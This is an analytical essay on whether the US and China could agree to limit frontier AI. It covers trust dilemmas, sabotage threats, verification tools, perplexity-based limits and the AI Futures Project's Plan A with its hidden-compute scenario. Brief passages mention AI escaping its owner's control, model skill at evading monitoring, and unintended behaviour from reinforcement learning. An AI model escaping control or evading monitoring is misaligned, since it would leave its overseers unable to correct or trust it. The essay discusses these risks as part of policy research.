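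A disarming attack would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse such an attack against a real enemy. Better AI could improve the attacker's simulations, but the attacker still wouldn't know how reliable they were. The defender could meanwhile add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Missile defense has the same problems, and a state that feared an effective defense could find ways to deliver nuclear weapons without missiles.

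Fearon also doubts that economic growth would help an AI leader conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. He argues that AI would not give its leader a strategic monopoly, but he accepts that it could bring some subnuclear gains, such as helping a country take territory that matters less to its opponent or helping China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

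Amodei is less confident in nuclear deterrence. He suggests that AI might locate submarines, manipulate the people who run nuclear forces or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda with no obvious moment to threaten a nuclear response. He thinks the stakes are too high to assume these methods will fail, though he doesn't claim that any of them will work.

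Fearon has the stronger argument about a first strike, because the attacker has to be almost certain of destroying all the defender's weapons, and the defender needs only a few to survive. Slower forms of pressure are harder to judge. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could make huge majorities of a population believe whatever its owner wanted, but partial control might still be very valuable to a rival.

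A state that expects to gain more by cheating alone is harder to deter. If Fearon is right, an agreement could therefore survive with much weaker inspection than Amodei's view implies.

But Karl Mueller warns that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, and this applies to cheating as well as to attacks. A government that expects a decisive lead may cheat even if Fearon is right about what AI can do. Mueller notes that companies and individuals have strong reasons to exaggerate AI's power to attract investment, and that the US government has relatively little influence on expectations.

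A state's beliefs could also make secret development less attractive. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. A government with that plan would want spies in American laboratories more than a secret frontier project of its own.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They argue that these assumptions, which seem to make a race necessary, imply that racing is self-defeating.

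One danger of cheating is war. AI would be decisive only if its military value jumped suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene in time. A rival that saw the jump coming would have reason to attack while it still could. Good security would stop the rival from keeping pace through leaked secrets, but it would also give the rival more reason to use force.

The leader might also lose control of its own AI. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its owner if it escaped control, and a sudden jump in capability would leave little time to develop safeguards. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and argue only that it is more likely, and would do more damage, if AI can provide a decisive military advantage.

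Finally, the few people in charge of a successful project could use it to take power at home. A race increases this risk because the work has to be quick and secret, which keeps legislatures and the public from supervising it. Winning the race could therefore end democracy in the United States, even if protecting democracy was the reason for racing.

Katzke and Futerman think these dangers put informed states in a trust dilemma. They think the fear of war might be enough to enforce an agreement.

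Katzke and Futerman's argument applies less neatly to a secret breach of a treaty than to an open race, because a rival will not attack a project it doesn't know about. They reply that a superintelligence project would be too big to hide, but then their argument relies heavily on the threat of discovery. The concentration of power would not deter every leader either, since some would expect to hold that power themselves. For a ruler who is confident of keeping both the secret and the power, the main remaining reason to comply is the risk of losing control of the AI.

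### How much fear is enough?

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government's decision depends on how dangerous it thinks its own project is. Suppose American leaders think their project has a 10 percent chance of ending in a loss of control. If they hold back, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which they consider just as bad, so they will go ahead. If inspections cut that 20 percent to 5 percent, they will hold back. But if they put the danger of their own project at only 1 percent, they will go ahead even with the inspections.

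The example counts only losses, because Katzke and Futerman assume that states want above all to survive. Governments may also want the advantage for its own sake. Suppose each side values joint restraint at 8, sole possession of a working superintelligence at 10, and a disaster or a rival's success at 0. In a race, each side has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The table shows how a government's choice changes with its estimate of the chance of disaster.

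| Estimated chance that a project ends in disaster | Cheating alone | Race | Chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 | 40% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.5 | 22% |
| 30% | 7 | 3.5 | None, if it trusts its rival |

A government faces a trust dilemma if it puts the danger above 20 percent, and a prisoner's dilemma if it puts it below. All three governments in the table would sign a treaty, because joint restraint is worth more to each of them than a race, but only the one that sees a 30 percent danger would keep the treaty if nobody were checking. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the two powers delay superintelligence. A participant in the online discussion of it similarly argued that a government must believe in the danger much more strongly to hold back when its rival could be secretly running a superintelligence than to sign the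 deal.

Even the most fearful government in the table should comply only if it thinks its rival is at least 78 percent likely to comply. If it suspects that the rival's leaders see only a 10 percent danger and that inspections are weak, it should expect the rival to cheat, and it will race too. An agreement can therefore fail because one side is not afraid enough, even if the other is sincere.

Governments show little sign of sharing an estimate of the danger. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that many American policymakers saw nothing to worry about, and that some denied AI posed any risks. Katzke and Futerman suggest that states could build trust by showing each other that they are rational. But a rational government that thinks the danger is small would still cheat in the first two rows of the table. To be trusted, a government would also have to show that it is worried. This is easy to fake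 in a speech, so spending heavily on safety or slowing its own laboratories would be better evidence.

### A little above the cap

Even if both governments fear AI, each may still be tempted to break an agreement secretly. Critics of the trust-dilemma argument point out that frightened governments would agree on a lower cap, and that each might still want a system slightly stronger than the cap allows.

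Suppose that AI of capability x brings its owner benefits of 8x, and that the most capable system anywhere creates a danger that reduces each side's payoff by x². If both sides keep to the same cap, each gets 8x − x², which reaches its maximum of 16 at x = 4. If one side secretly goes to 5 while the other stays at 4, and each unit of lead is worth another 2 to it, that side gets 40 − 25 + 2 = 17, so it gains by cheating.

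If the danger is twice as great, at 2x², the best cap falls to 2 and compliance is worth 8. A secret system at 2.5 is worth 20 − 12.5 + 1, or 8.5. Doubling the danger therefore halves both the size of the breach and the gain from it, but eliminates neither. At the best cap, the added benefits of a slightly stronger system almost equal the added danger, so even a modest advantage over the rival is enough to make cheating worthwhile. The temptation would disappear if the danger rose steeply just above the cap and both governments knew it.

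Cheating for a small gain is fairly easy to deter. If discovery would lead to a race worth nothing to either side, a 6 percent chance of being caught in time is enough in both versions of the example. However, a small breach is harder to notice than a large one. American and Japanese warships exceeded the Washington naval limits by modest amounts, and neither country gained a decisive advantage. A slightly stronger AI system might give a country such an advantage if it sped up the research that led to the next system.

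### Threatened sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think rival states could restrain each other without a treaty. They expect any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI to provoke rivals into sabotaging its project, so a state that foresees this has little reason to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

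The idea has one clear advantage over a treaty because a state can make the threat without its rival's consent. The threat also gives a lagging state some protection while the two sides negotiate an agreement, or after one collapses.

But a government cannot sabotage a project it has not found, so a well-hidden project defeats this kind of deterrence just as it defeats a treaty. Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble judging how close a rival is to AGI. Without agreed rules, they would also have to decide when ordinary commercial progress had become a bid for dominance. They could start a needless conflict by acting too early or miss their chance to act by waiting for certainty. Hendrycks and colleagues propose greater transparency about data centers to help with these judgments, but that would require some of the openness that makes governments reluctant to accept inspection.

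Even a government that finds a secret project may be afraid to act. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* discusses a proposed agreement that would rely on destroying a cheater's data centers, and points out that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is an argument against this approach. Nuclear powers refrain from attacking because they expect retaliation, and the United States might likewise leave Chinese data centers alone for fear of losing its own.

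This objection is strongest when the two sides are nearly even. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might gladly trade its own program for its rival's, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. Threatening to respond in kind would do little to deter that state. The leader would have to threaten something worse, which might not be credible, and it might not know who was behind a covert attack. Either side could end up in a larger war it had not intended.

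Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states communicate in advance how they would escalate and build data centers far from cities. Mueller replies that deliberately leaving American AI open to attack would be difficult, because private companies own most of it and spread it over many sites. A country also cannot maximize both its protection against attack and the vulnerability meant to reassure its rival.

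Brundage would use threats to enforce an agreement. He distinguishes striking a rival because its progress looks alarming from enforcing safety standards both sides defined beforehand. If a state knows exactly what will bring a response, it is less likely to provoke one by accident. The threat of sabotage is therefore more convincing as a way to enforce a treaty than as a replacement for one, although detection and escalation remain problems.

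### Speed and secrecy

The political scientist Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether slowing AI would make the world safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when everyone knows that powerful AI is coming but nobody knows how close a rival is to building it. She compares this to 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster progress would shorten the period of uncertainty, and advanced AI might then help governments predict how others would react to their moves.

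Brundage thinks speed is the danger. Under their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may each relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside testing before a release took days or weeks in 2025, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage fears that the balance between countries could change within weeks, too fast for diplomats to reach understandings like those that eventually stabilized the Cold War.

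They also differed on timing. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast.

Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to at least roughly track each other's progress through published test results and the amount of compute they use. She concedes that this openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that reveals its progress may fall behind one that doesn't. On her account, a poorly monitored treaty could make matters worse by slowing the work everyone can see and leaving governments to guess about the rest. Brundage also wants compliance checks, because without them each side would feel pressure to cut corners in case the other was cheating.

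## 2023 to 2026: must limits wait until compliance can be checked?

Research on how to check compliance with AI agreements is only a few years old. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found just a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 on checking frontier AI, whereas nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods. Governments can already see much of the hardware that AI development requires, but they have far more trouble finding out what it is computing.

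### What governments can check now

Satellites can photograph a large data center, and its power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips it can run. Intelligence agencies can add stolen documents and intercepted messages. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect such methods to make it harder for a state to leave a whole site out of its declarations, but they do not expect spies to supply steady, reliable information about every computation in a rival's data centers.

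Because the chip supply chain is concentrated, an agreement could also require each new chip to be registered at the factory and tracked to its buyer. Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would look for them with supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power data, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

Baker and colleagues divide the work of checking a state's AI activity into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared code and data produced the declared model, confirm that the model meets the rules, account for the remaining computing time at known data centers, and make sure there are no hidden data centers. A careful cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centers, the cheater will hide a data center, and the chance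 of detection will be 30 percent.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do all four tasks. Chips could keep records of their own activity. Devices on the network could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could compare a site's power use with the work it has declared. The remaining methods are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and spying. Governments could set up the interviews and whistleblower programs soon, though staff loyal to a secret project might not reveal it. The technical methods need much more research, and until that is done a determined state could probably get around them.

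Combining detection methods can help. If three independent methods each have a 50% chance of catching a secret run, together they have a seven-in-eight chance. That is the detection rate needed to deter a state that values being the only cheater at 10 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. But several methods can fail at once, as they might at a secret military site with a hand-picked staff.

Some checks already work without showing inspectors any secrets. In confidential computing, a chip runs an agreed program on private data and releases only the result, along with proof that it ran the right program. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the participants inspected the code together, then ran it on data they kept private from one another. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support the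 technique. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it for state secrets, because its designers did not plan for attacks by American or Chinese government hackers.

For more sensitive work, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both governments build and guard together. While a country trains a model in its own data center, the hardware there turns the program and data into a short string called a cryptographic commitment. The string does not reveal the program or data, but changing either one later would produce a different string. The country then brings the originals to the neutral data center, where computers confirm that they match the string, run the other side's tests, and output only the verdict. The tests can also stay secret, so the country cannot train a model just to pass them.

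Network devices that produce these commitments might take only several months to design and install. New features inside AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to develop them and then replace enough of the older chips. Governments would also worry about hidden flaws, since the known ways of examining the whole structure of an advanced chip destroy it. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that each bloc of countries could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. As an illustration, they suppose this might raise the cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

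They would also have inspectors examine about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one, but the chance would be less than 10 percent if only 100 had been tampered with. Sampling is therefore more useful against secret training, which takes many chips, than against the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

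| Method | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spying | Now | They seldom show what chips are computing |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Soon | Loyal staff may lie or keep quiet |
| Confidential computing on existing chips | Now, for commercial models | Skilled government hackers might break it |
| Network devices and power sensors | Months for the first, probably years for a full system | Researchers have yet to solve some technical problems |
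| New security features inside chips | Several years | Hidden flaws, and older chips without the features |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules about computations in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They expected rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can split a large training run among many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.

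Compliance with a high limit is easier to check than compliance with a low one. Baker and colleagues consider only activity on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and think governments might sensibly start with hundreds of thousands of chips. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is ten times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, so many forbidden runs would be too small for the methods Baker and colleagues describe.

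Scher and colleagues address this by restricting who may hold chips. Their 2026 conference version would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors who found a larger collection would not have to work out what its owner was computing, just as inspectors under the 1946 atomic plan would not have had to ask why someone had opened a uranium mine. However, a room of chips is much easier to hide than a mine.

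### What a limit should measure

A compute limit also becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today. That is more than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues count as a near-frontier model in 2025. To keep abilities where they were, governments would have to lower the limit to about 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of that size in three months, but would need two years for a run at the original limit.

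Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms, and check for violations through interviews and whistleblowers. Such research would be much harder to police than data centers, because a researcher can work out a better training method with few chips or none. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to keep renegotiating their technical thresholds. Daley adds that a model may gain new abilities without further training if its owner gives it more computing time to reason about each question. He still thinks compute is worth monitoring for now as a warning sign, but not as a measure of what a model can do.

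In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested measuring something closer to ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a common measure.

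Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over a text of N tokens its perplexity is

exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it one quarter has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, explains that OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99.

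Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specified milestone. An algorithm that lowers a model's perplexity brings the model closer to the limit even if the compute stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a commenter from METR, an AI evaluation group, considered this approach a clear improvement on measuring compute alone.

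Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news story about the reply, gives some of Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of ability, against 149 for o3, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

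Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet could still be very capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might have trouble with subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as gaming.

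Kaplan still worries that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make a model behave in unintended ways. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that developers could also use the delay to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues say that unused methods would accumulate, and that a rival could steal them or a company that left the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly. Under a treaty between states, this would leave less time to respond. Larsen and colleagues still favor a perplexity limit because it would gain some time and developers could improve the standard later.

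So far, this is a proposal for companies. Enforcing a perplexity limit in a treaty would require governments to have much more access than counting chips does. An inspector would have to run the model on text its developer had not seen and examine how the developer trained it. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall abilities, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Measuring these would probably require even more access. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. A government would have more reason to hesitate before revealing such figures to a military rival.

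### Better monitoring, better spying

Coe and Vaynman described the trade-off between proving compliance and keeping secrets. Daley argues that with AI this trade-off can become a loop in which solving one problem makes another worse.

Suppose two countries let each other's monitors receive brief reports on chip use, with no details of the models. AI could help the monitors detect a forbidden training run. It could also help them work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centers are, especially if they combined the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and records of equipment purchases. Because the monitors could store all this data and analyze it again with better AI, a cautious government has to consider what a rival might learn from the reports years from now.

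A state that fears spying may respond to better verification instruments by allowing less access. Its rival will then have more doubts about its compliance, and politicians who dislike the agreement can use those doubts to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying. Better instruments can thus make an agreement harder to reach, even though they work as intended.

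The standard is a political choice, as the choice between three and seven inspections was in 1963. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Engineers can estimate how often a system would miss a secret run or raise a false alarm, but they cannot decide how much risk a government should accept. Suppose tests show that a system would catch 70 percent of secret runs in time. An official who accepts the payoffs in the first prisoner's dilemma, where cheating alone is worth 4, needs a detection rate of 50 percent for deterrence and will consider the system adequate. An official who thinks cheating alone would be worth 10 needs almost 88 percent and will consider it inadequate. The two officials can accept the same test results and still disagree about the system because they value a lead differently.

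Daley thinks this gives opponents of an agreement an advantage. They can present any evasion they can imagine as proof that nobody can verify the agreement, and demand a remedy they know the other side will refuse. But some of their objections will point to real defects, and it may be hard to tell which ones.

The loop is probably strongest when monitoring depends on a rival's cooperation. Better satellites made SALT I easier to reach because each side could count the other's silos from space without permission. Satellites might also make it easier to agree on limits on very large data centers, but they would not help with limits on what happens inside them, because checking those requires access that the host can restrict.

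To slow the loop, Daley would have a technical body measure what each monitoring method reveals beyond compliance, limit how long anyone may keep the data, and let the inspected country audit how monitors used it. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, which is still far from doing so across a whole agreement. He also wants experts from both sides to test evasion methods together and report how uncertain their results are. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had already recommended exercises in which testers play the cheater. If governments agreed on the tests before negotiating, their opponents would find it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal came close.

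### Wait, start now or proceed in stages

Making an agreement depend on mature verification is risky if nobody can say in advance what verification will count as good enough. Many people who would impose this condition still want an agreement. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) predicts that agreements between rivals will be difficult to design or sustain without verification, and recommends that the US government set up a project to develop it, including a contract with Nvidia. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* presents verification tools as a way for both countries to slow down without naive trust. Baker and colleagues warn that a side that restrains itself could end up at a strategic disadvantage.

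The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, is the best historical example of a limit adopted before compliance could be checked. The Soviet Union violated it with a secret weapons program. That program did not change the balance of power, but a similar breach of AI limits would be far more dangerous if a secret lead proved decisive.

Other treaties suggest that governments can sometimes avoid both waiting and relying on trust by limiting what they can already check. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, and SALT I and the Washington naval treaty limited missiles and ships that rivals could count from outside. Governments might similarly limit the largest data centers first and leave small training runs for later.

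Waiting also has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues expect verification to become harder as chips spread to more places and supply chains become less concentrated. A five-year wait from Harack and colleagues' 2025 assessment would end in 2030, which may be too late if Brundage's forecast for 2027 is right. Governments that do not intend to sign a treaty may also have little reason to pay for verification, so it might never mature. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, because companies can use the same tools to reassure customers and regulators.

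Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments implemented it today, and say that governments lack the political will. This seems to contradict Harack and colleagues, who say that governments cannot yet verify rules on data center computations. Much of the difference comes from how much risk of leaks each group would accept. Harack and colleagues look for checks that protect even military secrets, while Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and acknowledge that this might expose sensitive information.

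Political will therefore depends partly on verification. A government may be unwilling to sign because of what inspectors would see, as Britain was between the world wars. Katzke and Futerman expect less of a problem, arguing that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. If so, it would fall outside the "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Their claim is doubtful, however, because companies train commercial models with the same kinds of chips, in the same data centers, that such a project would use.

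The INF Treaty gives Scher and colleagues some support. Soviet leaders came to accept inspectors at a missile factory within a few years, and that change of mind probably mattered more than any new instrument. Iraq's nuclear weapons program, however, escaped ten years of routine inspections, which shows the risk of relying on existing methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys the available methods on the assumption that key leaders are committed to cooperating. It also notes that the United States might not need an agreement if chip export controls and very strong security preserved its lead. Leaders who believe they can preserve a lead this way will be less committed to cooperating than the survey assumes.

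Under Daley's own proposal, the United States and China would begin by declaring in advance any training run above an agreed size and letting a joint body monitor it. Undeclared runs above that size would be illegal, but there would be no cap. He thinks this could appeal to both governments if they expect AI development to continue and doubt that a small lead will last. A government that expects a large and permanent lead would have no reason to join.

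A state that keeps such an agreement loses much less if its rival cheats, because it has not stopped its own training. If the payoff from complying while the rival cheats rises from 1 to 1.8, the state needs to be only about 17 percent sure that its rival will comply, compared with 50 percent in the earlier trust dilemma. But an agreement that only gives warning also does less good. If joint compliance is worth 3.3 instead of 4, the required confidence rises to 40 percent.

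Declarations could also make a close race more dangerous, because each government would learn how far ahead or behind it was. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this knowledge can tempt both sides to cut corners when the gap is small. Declarations are also unreliable if nobody checks them. The Soviet Union reported false whale catches for more than two decades before observers joined its ships. Monitoring also has to work during training, because if it detects a forbidden run only after the model is finished and copied, Daley says, it provides information but no warning. He would add quick challenges to suspicious activity and gradually increasing penalties, starting with more inspections or a temporary loss of access to the other side's market.

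Working in stages can lead to stronger agreements, but it has often been slow. The IAEA got much better tools after 1991, once Iraq had exposed the weakness of the old ones. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later built its ideas into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley thinks that would be too slow for AI and proposes short rounds of testing, which countries could begin separately or unofficial groups could run.

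Scher and colleagues also have a staged version of their agreement, and AI companies could take some early steps without a treaty. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies first disclose how they use their compute, with independent auditors checking the figures, and then shift compute away from making AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts the share of compute it uses for that purpose from 64 to 19 percent and uses most of the rest to serve customers. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They do not expect the delay to be enough by itself, and would use it to set up something more durable, such as the agreement Scher and colleagues propose. If Harack and colleagues are right about the timing, a year is long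 enough to build the first network devices for checking compliance but probably too short to put a complete system in place.

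## July 2026: Plan A and the secret project it must withstand

Larsen and Dean also helped write a much more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a small group of AI forecasters, published on July 9, 2026. It sets out a deal between the United States and China that is supposed to hold even if each side cheats as much as it can. The proposal is written as a story in which the two countries reach the deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms control deal, which gives both countries time to make their systems safe without worrying that the other will race ahead.

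The six authors call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, their individual estimates of the chance that it happens range from 3 to 15 percent. In their own analysis, the deal also has about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

### How the deal would work

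The writer Scott Alexander, who drafted some of the scenario, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A*. The American and Chinese governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The governments would tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that they complied.

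The governments then have to find the chips already in use. Most are in data centers the size of small cities, each using as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators would trace the rest through chip companies' customer records. By one estimate, investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

Next, each country moves its chips into licensed data centers called "whitesites", where the other country's inspectors can install monitoring devices and check that nobody has tampered with them. Alexander says the devices could be ready in one or two years, while Harack and colleagues estimate five.

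With nearly all chips accounted for, the two governments set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it at the same time and the same rate. Companies keep training and selling models below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant people, and use AI systems at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Most of the progress under the ceiling comes from adding chips, while the authorities hold back improvements in algorithms. Forethought estimates that the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan favors chips because a secret project can copy a better algorithm but not a data center. Companies would also have to publish all their AI research, and a body called the Consortium would decide which techniques were too dangerous to use.

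Finally, each country puts its data centers where its rival can destroy them. The American ones go to Mongolia, and their chips need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. The Chinese ones go to Canada and need messages from the United States. If China caught the United States cheating, it would stop the messages and destroy the data centers, and the United States could do the same to China. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. The consultants on atomic control in 1946 had wanted a state that seized the atomic plants on its territory to face rivals with similar plants. Under Plan A, a state that broke the deal would lose most of its own data centers.

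### A project on hidden chips

Alexander assumes the worst case, in which China has hidden all of the missing 1.5 percent and is using it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. He reports the authors' estimate that such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The figure of 1.5 percent seems close to Plan A's own worst case. In that case, according to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, China builds its secret site under a hydroelectric dam. Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates an 80 percent chance that a competent Chinese effort, if it started diverting chips a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the scenario, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100 chips at the start of 2029, and about half of it is used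 for AI research. The hidden project in one branch has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s.

The authors expect such a project to be slow because AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need chips. Their best guess is that a tenth of the compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times, as Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work*, explains. If the same slowdown applied to every further tenfold cut, a hidden project would take

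T = T₀ × s^(log₁₀ r)

where T₀ is how long the explosion would take in an open race, r is how many times less compute the hidden project has, and s is the slowdown for each tenfold cut.

Suppose an explosion would take one year with all 100 million chips used for research. A project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would have 3 million, so r is 33 and T is about 15 years. This calculation is far simpler than the authors' model, but it shows how much the answer depends on each assumption.

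| Change to the example | Years the hidden project needs |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| It has 500,000 chips instead of 3 million | 62 |
| The slowdown is 8 for each tenfold cut | 24 |
| An open race would take six months | 8 |
| The slowdown is 3.5 for each tenfold cut | 7 |
| The leading company in an open race has only a quarter of the research chips | 5 |
| Better algorithms make each hidden chip as useful as ten | 2.6 |

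The number of hidden chips greatly affects how long the project takes, but it takes more than a decade across the whole range considered. Better algorithms shorten it the most. Algorithmic progress also affects the estimate of s, and Larsen says that most of the uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving now. He adds that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing.

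In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can take over the coding in AI research. The authors would worry much more about a secret project that began after that point, because it could start with AI systems that already did much of the work.

A slow project is also more likely to be discovered. If spies have a 10 percent chance of finding a project each year, it has about a 48 percent chance of staying hidden for seven years and a 21 percent chance of staying hidden for 15. A slow project would also need replacement chips. One reader in the AI Futures Project's online discussion thought most AI chips break after about five years of use, and the project could not easily buy more once both governments were watching the factories.

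However, the deal might not last as long as the project. If the 48 percent chance of collapse or impairment is spread evenly over ten years, it rises to more than 60 percent over 15. A government might therefore start a secret project without expecting to finish it, to have a head start if the deal failed.

### Chips that have already gone missing

Smuggling gives some idea of how hard chips would be to trace. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, which is roughly 3 percent of the world's stock and about as much as the American company xAI had at the time. That is twice the share Plan A expects investigators to miss.

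The smuggling continued in 2026. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organization C4ADS, identifies several active routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. If a chip was shipped through Southeast Asia, its manufacturer's records might end with a customer in a country the chip has since left.

The 98.5 percent estimate could still be right despite these figures. Many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary Chinese data centers that inspectors would count, and 660,000 chips would be only a third of 1 percent of the scenario's 2029 stock. The estimate depends more on what happens to the much larger number of chips that companies will sell before any deal. If China expected a deal, it could use the same smuggling routes to build a reserve of chips, and the investigators would need China's help to find them.

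### When a few chips are enough

Alexander accepts that the deal cannot last forever. He writes that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, no deal between countries that distrust each other will work, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

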